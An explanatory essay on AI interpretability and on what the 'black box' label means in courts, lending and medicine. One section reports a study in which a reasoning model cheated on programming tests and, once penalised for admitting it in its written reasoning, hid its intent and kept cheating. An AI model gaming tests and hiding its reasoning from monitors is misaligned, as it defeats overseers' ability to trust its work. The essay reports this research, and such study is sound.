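The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. SiLU leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into almost zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines the activation's strength and sign. The neuron then multiplies another fixed list, *w*, by *a* and adds the result to *x*. Later layers work on the new list, and the last one turns the result into probabilities for the next token.

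A positive activation adds *w* and a negative one subtracts it. The two operations can have quite different effects, so some researchers count each neuron as two "poles".

To find out what makes a neuron fire, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and read the passages that produce the strongest activations. If nearly all of these passages are about the *Titanic*, the researchers call it a Titanic neuron. They can then switch the neuron off and see which of the model's predictions get worse.

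### Why researchers stopped reading neurons

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an early network for recognising images, that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they seem to have several unrelated meanings.

Neurons in language models looked even harder to read. In 2023 a project at OpenAI had one model write a short description of each neuron in an older model, then use the description to guess where the neuron would fire. Cammarata, who started the project, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons counted as interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure. Also in 2023, Anthropic had a rater score the neurons of a small model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form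 any hypothesis about it.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across several neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts.

| Concept in the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can measure how much "cat" there is by multiplying the neurons' values by the numbers in the cat row and adding the results. For a picture of a cat, this sum is 1. The car and boat rows each give −0.5, and the network can ignore negative results. If the picture has both a cat and a car, the neurons' values are 0.5 and 0.87, and the cat and car sums are each about 0.5, which is weaker but still correct. If a cat, a car and a boat are all present, the values cancel out and the network detects nothing.

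Packing concepts into shared neurons works only if the concepts rarely occur at the same time, which is true of most things people write about. Adding neurons can make room for many more concepts, because the number of patterns that barely interfere with one another can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks that packed concepts in this way.

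If superposition is widespread, there is little point in interpreting neurons one at a time. In the table, neuron 2 responds to both cars and boats only because that arrangement happened to fit. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the concepts that share neurons.

1. They record the activations of a layer, *h*, on a large amount of text.
2. They train a second network to turn each record into a longer list of "features", *f*, none of them negative, and to rebuild the record from that list.
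3. They choose the second network's numbers to make ‖*h* − *Df*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …) as small as possible. Here *Df* is the rebuilt record, so the first part is the rebuilding error. The other part grows when many features are active, and a larger λ makes the network use fewer of them.
4. They read the passages on which each feature is strongest, and give it a name.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Some features responded to DNA sequences, others to Hebrew text, legal language or statements about nutrition. An evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons rated the features much easier to interpret.

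But researchers who study the features are studying a copy of the network, and the copies were poor. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the numbers at one layer of a language model with the best available autoencoder's version of them usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a behaviour through several layers would need several autoencoders, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

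By December 2025, some leading researchers had lowered their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues wrote that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead work directly on specific safety problems and measure its progress by experiment.

### Reading neurons again

A month later, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that accounting for what a model does takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, went much further in an essay that October. He argued that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition all along.

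He blames the messy last layer of InceptionV1 on faults in the network's design, and says weak tools made the problem look worse. When he retrained the network with ordinary modern improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were right, the small networks should have packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while the larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

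He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The shared shape would be weak evidence if somebody had merely noticed it afterwards, since almost any two objects have something in common. A better test is to show the network a bare V, or a cat from behind.

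Cammarata describes a pattern in language models that he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" during training, and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

Cammarata roughly estimates that 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent, and even 2 per cent is about 65,000 poles. Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary, and included a number mainly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one. The figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, the Titanic neuron's strongest activations concern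 the ship, while its weak ones include other voyages and steam engines. The figures also depend on what counts as one job, since the same idiom in two languages could be one or two.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give another reason why neurons had seemed to respond to unrelated things. They looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about password-cracking and on another about the Bible. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the first answer is a program called John the Ripper and the second is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what makes the neuron fire does not mention John. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of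 the cases they sampled.

The most detailed tests are in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire. They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using a neuron's description, a separate model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description, they recovered 73 per cent of the loss that a simulation could have repaired, at least where the neuron fired strongly. They could also use a description to write text on which the neuron fired more strongly than on anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

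These results are much better evidence than a label that merely sounds right, because a wrong description would have failed the tests. They are less impressive for somebody who wants to use a neuron as an alarm. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the predictions are wrong 5 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron fires. A thousand passages would produce about one correct alarm and 50 false ones. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

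### How many neurons does an answer need?

Tigges and colleagues also measured how many neurons matter at any one moment. Their model is a "mixture of experts", in which a router in each layer picks a few groups of neurons for each token and the rest stay idle. When the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups and set the others to zero, the model's average error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent.

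By the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, if a model with Chinchilla's average error became 2.9 per cent worse, it would only match one trained with about a quarter of the computing power. The comparison is rough because the law describes a different family of models, but the weak activations evidently contribute to the model's performance.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. This group of researchers allowed each model the same 2.9 per cent rise and counted how many neurons it had to keep. Within a family of models, the larger ones needed a smaller *share* of their neurons but a larger *number*. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, while the share it needs falls only from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The number that it needs for each token is therefore about twenty times as high.

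| Family | Size (adjustable numbers) | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The group also found that 320 out of 4,096 understates the share of neurons that the rule keeps, because the count leaves out a group of neurons that is always switched on. With those included, the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, and a more efficient selection method would keep 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked very selective partly because the router had sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. Nobody has yet checked whether this also happens in the model Goodfire tested.

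The falling share supports Goodfire's claim that neurons are sensible units to study. The rising number makes it harder for a person to follow an answer from start to finish. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 33 days of continuous work to get through one token from the largest Gemma 3 model.

### Naming parts and explaining behaviour

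One researcher called Cammarata's essay a major moment in the history of science, but others were unconvinced. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. Cammarata agrees that some readers took the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

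The 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent figures could both be right, because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles whose job somebody can describe. A model's inner workings also include how those parts combine to produce an answer. Someone may know that a certain neuron adds "John" and still not know why the model names the right author for the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons had something to do with that fact.

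For a few very small networks, researchers have explained the behaviour as well as the parts. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a network that adds whole numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They discovered that the network turns each number into an angle. For numbers *a* and *b*, it works out the cosines and sines of *ka* and *kb*, where *k* is a multiple of 2π/113, and combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

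cos(*ka* + *kb*) = cos *ka* cos *kb* − sin *ka* sin *kb*.

The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score that depends on cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The cosine is highest when *c* is the correct answer, and using several values of *k* makes the correct answer stand out from its neighbours. This explanation lets a reader say why the network is right and predict the effect of removing one of the angles. Nobody has a similar explanation of how a large language model writes a legal argument.

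In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed that a list of a system's parts can fall far short of explaining how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* they applied the methods of brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, as it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers fully understand this chip, so Jonas and Kording could compare what the methods found with how it actually works.

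Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn, much as a neuroscientist might study people with damage to different parts of the brain. Nearly half of the removals stopped all three games, and about as many had no effect. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors help with simple operations such as adding two numbers, and Donkey Kong happened to depend on some that the other games did not use. A neuroscientist might have mistaken those for transistors specialized for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also matched transistors' activity to the brightness of the screen and looked for patterns across the whole chip. They found real regularities, but none that revealed how the chip processes information.

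Interpretability researchers can record and change every part of a network as often as they like, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Jonas and Kording could do the same with their simulated chip, but that was not enough to explain how it worked. Their study is a reason not to read too much into labels such as "the John neuron". It does not show that labels are useless, since an engineer working out how a chip adds two numbers also has to know what each transistor does.

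Hilton's very low figure makes more sense given what ARC wants from an explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to use facts about the procedure a model has learned to calculate how often it will fail catastrophically, without observing a failure. An explanation that met ARC's standard would replace the millions of trials that testers need to rule out such rare failures. A description that repairs 73 per cent of the damage to one neuron is far from meeting it.

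*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related objection. People want to understand models partly because models can behave unexpectedly in untested situations. Descriptions that work on familiar text might fail on gibberish, newly invented patterns, or prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The post suggests that an explanation should help people predict a model's behavior more accurately than reading the prompt would.

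Labels can be useful well before anyone reaches that standard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than a detector trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly forgotten dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the forgetting methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

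### Could a full explanation be impossible?

Everything so far might be a practical limit that better tools will move. Some researchers have looked for limits that would remain.

A network's behaviour may have several explanations, with no reason to prefer one over the others. For example, a network that computes whether two switches are in different positions could check that at least one switch is on and that they are not both on. It could also check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. If a network contains both mechanisms and averages their results, each mechanism alone gives the right answer for every input. A researcher who isolates one and finds that it reproduces the network's behaviour may therefore think it is the full explanation.

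In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether a neural network's behaviour has only one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, and judged the candidates by standards common in the field. They regularly found several circuits (sets of connected parts) that reproduced the same behaviour. A single circuit could also have several interpretations, and one procedure could match different parts of the network.

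Observers couldn't tell Ashby's wheel and electrical circuit apart because they couldn't see inside them. Méloux and colleagues could see everything inside their networks, so the ambiguity came from the standards they applied. A stricter standard might remove some of it. In the example of the switches, disabling each mechanism inside the complete network would show that both contribute. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. An engineer who only wants to predict and control a network may accept any explanation that makes this possible.

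A greater worry is that the methods may produce explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out that several ways of interpreting networks, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose numbers are random and which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. It would help to compare Cammarata's 90 per cent with how often the same method finds "one main job" in a network with scrambled numbers. inneratom-ai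 plan their own labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

An explanation may also exist but take too long to find. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that produces a certain behaviour in a network of just 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ sets of neurons to consider, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many searches of this kind are intractable. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no method can do them quickly for every network, and for many of them no fast method can even guarantee a good approximation.

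These proofs are about the worst case, and the networks that people train may be easier to analyze. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham also found more modest questions that a computer can answer quickly. For example, a researcher can remove neurons one by one until the network's answer changes. The neurons left just before the change form a circuit that still produces the original answer, and at least one of them is essential to it. This circuit may be much larger than the smallest one, but it shows something true about how the network reached its answer.

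Even a small circuit that a computer finds quickly might make no sense to people. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argued in 2025 that neural networks contain explanations that people can extract and understand. They present part of this view, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, as a conjecture that must be true for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. The principle is nearly the opposite of Humphreys's view that computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings. The network that adds on a clock supports the conjecture, since people recognised what it was doing although nobody had told it about trigonometry. But familiar explanations are most likely to turn up in small networks that do arithmetic, and the field's need for the conjecture is not evidence that it is true. Nobody has proved whether large models have an explanation that people could follow.

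### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text seems to show how a model solved a problem, without the need to study its neurons.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects what the model does, and training can weaken that connection. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote openly about this in its reasoning, so a second model that read the reasoning could catch much of the cheating. But when the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

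Training adjusts a network's numbers in whatever way lowers the penalty. When the penalty is on its written reasoning, a model can lower it by giving up the cheating or by leaving out the sentence that mentions it, and the second doesn't require any intent to deceive. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

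## Does calling a model a black box mislead the people who rely on it?

Researchers who call a language model a black box usually mean that nobody can yet explain its answers from its parts. That is still true, even if most of its neurons turn out to have one main function. But defendants and borrowers also hear the phrase used about risk scores and refused loans, and they may draw conclusions that don't follow, such as that nobody could ever explain the method or that nobody is to blame for a mistake.

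### Secrecy and complexity

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to eluding a police officer and did not contest a charge of driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. The program rated Loomis high risk, and he appealed because he could not examine how it had reached that rating.

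In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether using COMPAS at sentencing violates a defendant's right to due process. One possible reason was that the program is proprietary, which makes its scientific validity hard to challenge. The court ruled unanimously that judges may consider COMPAS scores if they observe certain limits. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, emphasises in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* (2016) that the sentencing judge had other, independent reasons for the decision.

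Judges must also receive written warnings about the score. According to the eDiscovery Daily Blog, one warning is that the program's proprietary nature has been used as a reason not to disclose how it weighs factors. A judge who reads this learns that the weighting is undisclosed, but still doesn't know how it works.

Danielle Citron, in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, a comment on the ruling, calls the score a "trade-secret protected black box". The trade secret is the larger obstacle here. The company's own guide for practitioners gives the general form of its score for violent reoffending:

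score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × problems with education and work + *w*₅ × history of non-compliance.

The company keeps the weights, *w*₁ to *w*₅, secret. A lawyer who had them could work out on a pocket calculator how much a defendant's age had counted, so a court could end most of this opacity by ordering the company to disclose these five numbers. The same order would achieve little for a large neural network, because the lawyer couldn't work out the effect of age from its billions of weights. Judges who think of both systems simply as black boxes may accept a warning about the first when they could have found out how it used age, or demand disclosure of the second when it won't help.

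Disclosing the weights would not have revealed everything that mattered about COMPAS either. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, describes how the news organisation ProPublica compared the program's ratings with later arrests. Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. This can happen even when a rating means the same thing for everybody, as in this invented example with 1,000 people in each group.

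| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated high risk | 500, of whom 300 are arrested again | 250, of whom 150 are arrested again |
| Rated low risk | 500, of whom 100 are arrested again | 750, of whom 150 are arrested again |
| Not arrested again | 600 | 700 |
| Rated high risk but not arrested again | 200 of the 600, or 33% | 100 of the 700, or 14% |

In both groups, police arrest 60 per cent of the people rated high-risk again, and 20 per cent of those rated low-risk. Yet among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in the other group to have been rated high-risk. The difference comes from the higher rate of repeat arrests in group A, so nobody could find it by reading the formula alone. ProPublica found it from outside, using records of scores and arrests.

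### Can an organisation plead ignorance?

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, objects to the label mainly because it gives organisations an excuse. Somebody chose to build or buy the system for a purpose and judged it good enough. They must have had reasons, even if poor ones, and outsiders can ask what these were, which alternatives the organisation rejected and how it tested the system. Kroll calls the idea of a purely opaque computer system a "category error" because it treats the results of people's choices as a property of the machine.

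Kroll gives the example of online advertising, where it is hard to say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement. Companies still spend heavily on these systems because they can measure clicks and profits. They have collected the information they wanted, and if they can't explain an individual advertisement, it is because they chose a design that doesn't allow it.

Kroll also imagines a lender whose model learns that well-dressed applicants are more likely to repay. Clothes may be a good guide to income, but wearing nice ones does not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants who heard about the rule could borrow a suit. A careful review should reject such a model. The reviewers would need to know that it uses clothing, but not how every calculation inside it works.

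Some legal scholars have compared harm from computer systems to pollution, a side effect that nobody fully foresees. Kroll replies that calling the harm unforeseeable amounts to apologising for it in advance. Doctors can't foresee every result of a treatment, yet we still hold them to a standard of care. On this view, an organisation that uses a system it can't adequately check has committed malpractice.

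This is a strong argument about responsibility but a weaker one about understanding. Kroll writes that people can always examine and explain how a system operates, but admits that machine-learned systems are generally hard to understand at that level. He adds that engineers can choose designs that are easier to analyse. They often can for a credit score, as the readable pneumonia model showed for hospital records. But nobody knows how to build a system that has the abilities of a leading language model and whose workings people can follow. Users also keep finding new purposes for such a model, so its developer cannot judge in advance whether it is fit for all of them.

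These objections don't refute the charge of malpractice. A hospital that can't find out whether a language model is safe for choosing drug doses can decide not to use it for that. Even if nobody understands how the model works, that doesn't explain why the hospital used it.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long required American lenders that turn down an application to give the applicant specific reasons, or explain how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a certain score is not enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

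The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, applied this rule to what it called "black-box" models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It wrote that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence. Lenders may use a second program to approximate a complicated model and list likely reasons for a refusal, but they must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. If the second program listed "too many recent loans" when the model had relied on the applicant's address, the notice would be clear and specific but false. The bureau acknowledged that checking might not be possible for less interpretable models, in which case the lender should not use them.

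CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular among dozens of documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not abolish the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and from Regulation B, the rule that puts the Act into effect. CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that circulars are statements of policy and impose no legal requirements on companies. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three main changes that Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) describes concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, not the reasons for a refusal.

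*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that a new circular, 2026-03, restated the duty in May 2026. This may be a mistake, since the old circular was numbered 2022-03. Either way, the Act still binds lenders even though the bureau withdrew its explanation of it.

### Are people any easier to understand?

Describing an algorithm as a black box can also suggest that a human expert is not one. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) tested whether people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. They ran three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online. One was about a judge assessing a defendant, one about a recruiter watching video interviews and one about a radiologist reading scans. In each experiment, half the people considered a human decision-maker and half considered an algorithm doing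 the same job.

Everyone rated their understanding of how the decision-maker worked, from 1 for none to 7 for complete. Some did so straight away, while others first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to make people notice what they don't know. The table gives the average ratings.

| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
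| Algorithm in place of the judge | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm in place of the recruiter | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm in place of the radiologist | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People were at first much more confident that they understood the humans than the algorithms, but having to explain the process lowered their confidence about the humans more. For the judge, the gap in confidence between human and algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. People also overestimated their understanding of the algorithms, though by less.

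Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person makes it the same way. To test this, they told some people that judging a defendant's risk is easy, even for ordinary people, and told others that it is very difficult. Among those told it was easy, ratings fell after the attempt to explain by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, ratings fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

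In another experiment, some people first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm. This reduced the later fall in their ratings for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36, but made no clear difference for the algorithm. It seems people had been using themselves as a model of the radiologist, and stopped when they had reason to think the comparison was bad.

People also expect less explanation from humans than from algorithms. *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* describes three further experiments in which people rated how much a decision-maker should have to explain its decisions. The average was 5.79 out of 7 for an algorithm assessing a defendant and 5.17 for a judge. The gap was larger for recruiting (5.66 against 4.73) and smaller for medical scans (5.77 against 5.43).

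*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports similar results from medicine. In five experiments with 2,699 people, a false sense of understanding doctors made people more reluctant to use algorithms. In one experiment, described in Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), people rated how well they understood the way a dermatologist or an algorithm checks scans for skin cancer, tried to explain it, and rated themselves again. In an earlier version of the research (Cadario, 2020), the average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor, but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm.

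Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that human and algorithmic decision-makers are often both black boxes. Their experiments show only that members of the public know less about judges and radiologists than they think. A radiologist could have written a much better account of reading a scan. Experts don't have full insight into their own minds, and psychologists have found that people's explanations of their own choices are often wrong, but Bonezzi and colleagues didn't test experts.

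Bonezzi and colleagues also write that judges are under no obligation to explain how they make decisions. This is too sweeping, because judges in many countries must give reasons for a sentence. An appeal court can check those reasons and overturn the sentence if the evidence doesn't support them, without knowing what went on in the judge's brain. Loomis knew which other factors the judge had relied on, but he couldn't question the score in the same way.

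In 2018 Vijay Pande, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that we should worry less about AI because it is no more of a black box than human intelligence, which we already trust. Berjon, in *Fear the Black Box*, replied that Pande had gone from optimism to unwarranted confidence. We can't see inside people's heads either, but we have long experience of how they fail, and most of us can tell when a colleague is tired or guessing. A neural network can fail on an input that no person would find difficult, and its wrong answer may look just as confident as its other answers. If many hospitals use the same network, they may also all make the same mistake.

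### Does the choice of words matter?

None of the experiments on judges, recruiters and doctors varied the words "black box". To measure the effect of the label, researchers could give everyone the same model and facts about its accuracy, but describe it as a black box to only half of them. They would then need to record whether people followed its good advice and rejected its bad advice. If the label made people reject both, it would have reduced their trust without improving their judgement.

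There is some indirect evidence that wording matters. *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* describes a European survey that asked patients with life-threatening heart disease whether a model should decide who receives an implanted defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. Patients were more supportive when they thought of the model as personalised risk prediction than when they thought of it as AI, but most were still sceptical of leaving the decision to any algorithm.

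Cadario and colleagues tested two versions of a Google advertisement for an app that checks moles for skin cancer. One said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and the other said that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. The advertisements appeared 14,013 times in total, and the longer description nearly doubled the share of people who clicked, from 3.29 to 6.36 per cent. However, clicking on the advertisement doesn't show that someone would rely on the app for a diagnosis.

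They also showed people a simple diagram of how the diagnosis works. In one experiment, people were 0.57 points less willing to use the algorithm than a doctor without the diagram, but the gap almost disappeared with it. In another, the gap shrank from 1.08 points to 0.58.

Cadario and colleagues see this as good news, because medical algorithms often outperform doctors and patients are reluctant to use them. It could also be a warning, because a patient may feel they understand an algorithm while knowing almost nothing about when it will fail. One diagram, for example, explained that a machine-learning algorithm compares a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous ones, which describes the task but not the patterns the algorithm uses.

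Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing they could read an explanation of an algorithm made people think they understood it better, which could lead them to rely on it without good reason. A company could therefore increase its customers' trust by adding a "How this works" button, even if hardly anyone pressed it. Dropping the words "black box" might have a similar effect, but this is an untested guess.

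### When people hear that there is no problem

The best argument for the label is that it warns people not to assume a system will keep working in new conditions. If nobody knows what a hospital's network is responding to, nobody can say which changes in treatment would make its predictions wrong, and a danger like the asthma pattern could go unnoticed.

A readable model can also fail in new conditions. The HadCM3 team can read every line of its climate model but still not know exactly how wrong it is about the end of the century. But people who can follow a model are more likely to spot an assumption that is about to stop holding.

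Some people with a stake in AI have denied that the problem exists. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz submitted written evidence to a House of Lords committee studying large language models. The firm noted that advocates of AI safety rules often mention the black-box nature of AI models, and claimed that recent advances had "resolved this issue". It was arguing for open-source models, which anyone can download and inspect.

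Interpretability researchers rejected the claim, and their published work contradicted it. The features Anthropic's researchers published that October came from one layer of a small model, and nobody has since explained how a whole commercial language model works.

If a lawmaker had believed the firm, they would have had less reason to require tests or to ask what a company does when its model behaves unexpectedly. Calling the models black boxes would have been vague but much closer to the truth.

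Courts in England and Wales made a similar mistake about far simpler software, an accounting system called Horizon that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. From 1999 onwards, Horizon showed shortfalls at many branches, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the sub-postmasters who ran those branches, charging them with theft, fraud or false accounting. Some went to prison, including Seema Misra, who was pregnant when a judge sentenced her in 2010.

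Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, partly because it seemed burdensome once computers were so widely used. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. That presumption sounds reasonable for a speed camera or a clock, but a sub-postmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon needed evidence of its faults, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more of it before her trial.

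In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's. In 2024 Parliament took the very unusual step of quashing hundreds more by passing a law. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began asking for evidence on whether and how to change the presumption for evidence produced by software.

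The case supports the label in one respect, because Horizon was a black box to the defendants, the courts and the juries, and they would have done better to treat it as one and ask who had checked it. But the case also supports Kroll. Fujitsu kept records of known errors in Horizon, so the faults were not beyond human understanding. The Post Office would also have misled the courts if it had told them that Horizon was too complex for anyone to understand. It would have been more useful to tell them that the defence could not inspect Horizon and that the people who could had found faults.

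The presumption is even harder to apply to neural networks. A court can ask whether an accounting program added up the transactions correctly, but a network may do every multiplication correctly, as its engineers intended, and still give a false answer. So showing that the computer was "working properly" would be very little evidence that its answer was true.

### Are neural networks white boxes?

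Some researchers think neural networks are the opposite of black boxes. In the essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope call them white boxes, because their developers can read and change every number inside them with almost no effort. Nobody can do this to a human brain, so a parent who wants an honest child has to rely on rewards, punishments and example.

Training makes this adjustment automatically. If *L* measures how badly the network did on some examples and *w* is one of its numbers, a computer works out how *L* would change if *w* changed slightly, and then replaces *w* with

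*w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*.

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which *L* rises as *w* rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer moves *w* a little in whichever direction improves the result. It does this for billions of numbers at once, and no person has to know what any of them does.

Critics replied that being able to read and edit the numbers is little use to someone who doesn't know which ones to change. A biologist can read a person's whole genome and edit parts of it without knowing how to make that person better at chess. The training rule solves this problem only when *L* measures what the developer wants. Baker and colleagues could adjust every number in their network, but with the penalty they chose, it learned to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

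Both sides agree about what developers can do, and much of their disagreement is about terminology. Software testers would call a developer's own network a white box because the developer can inspect its internals, but many people take "white box" to mean that somebody understands those internals. The same network may still be a black box in every sense to a customer who can only type questions into it.

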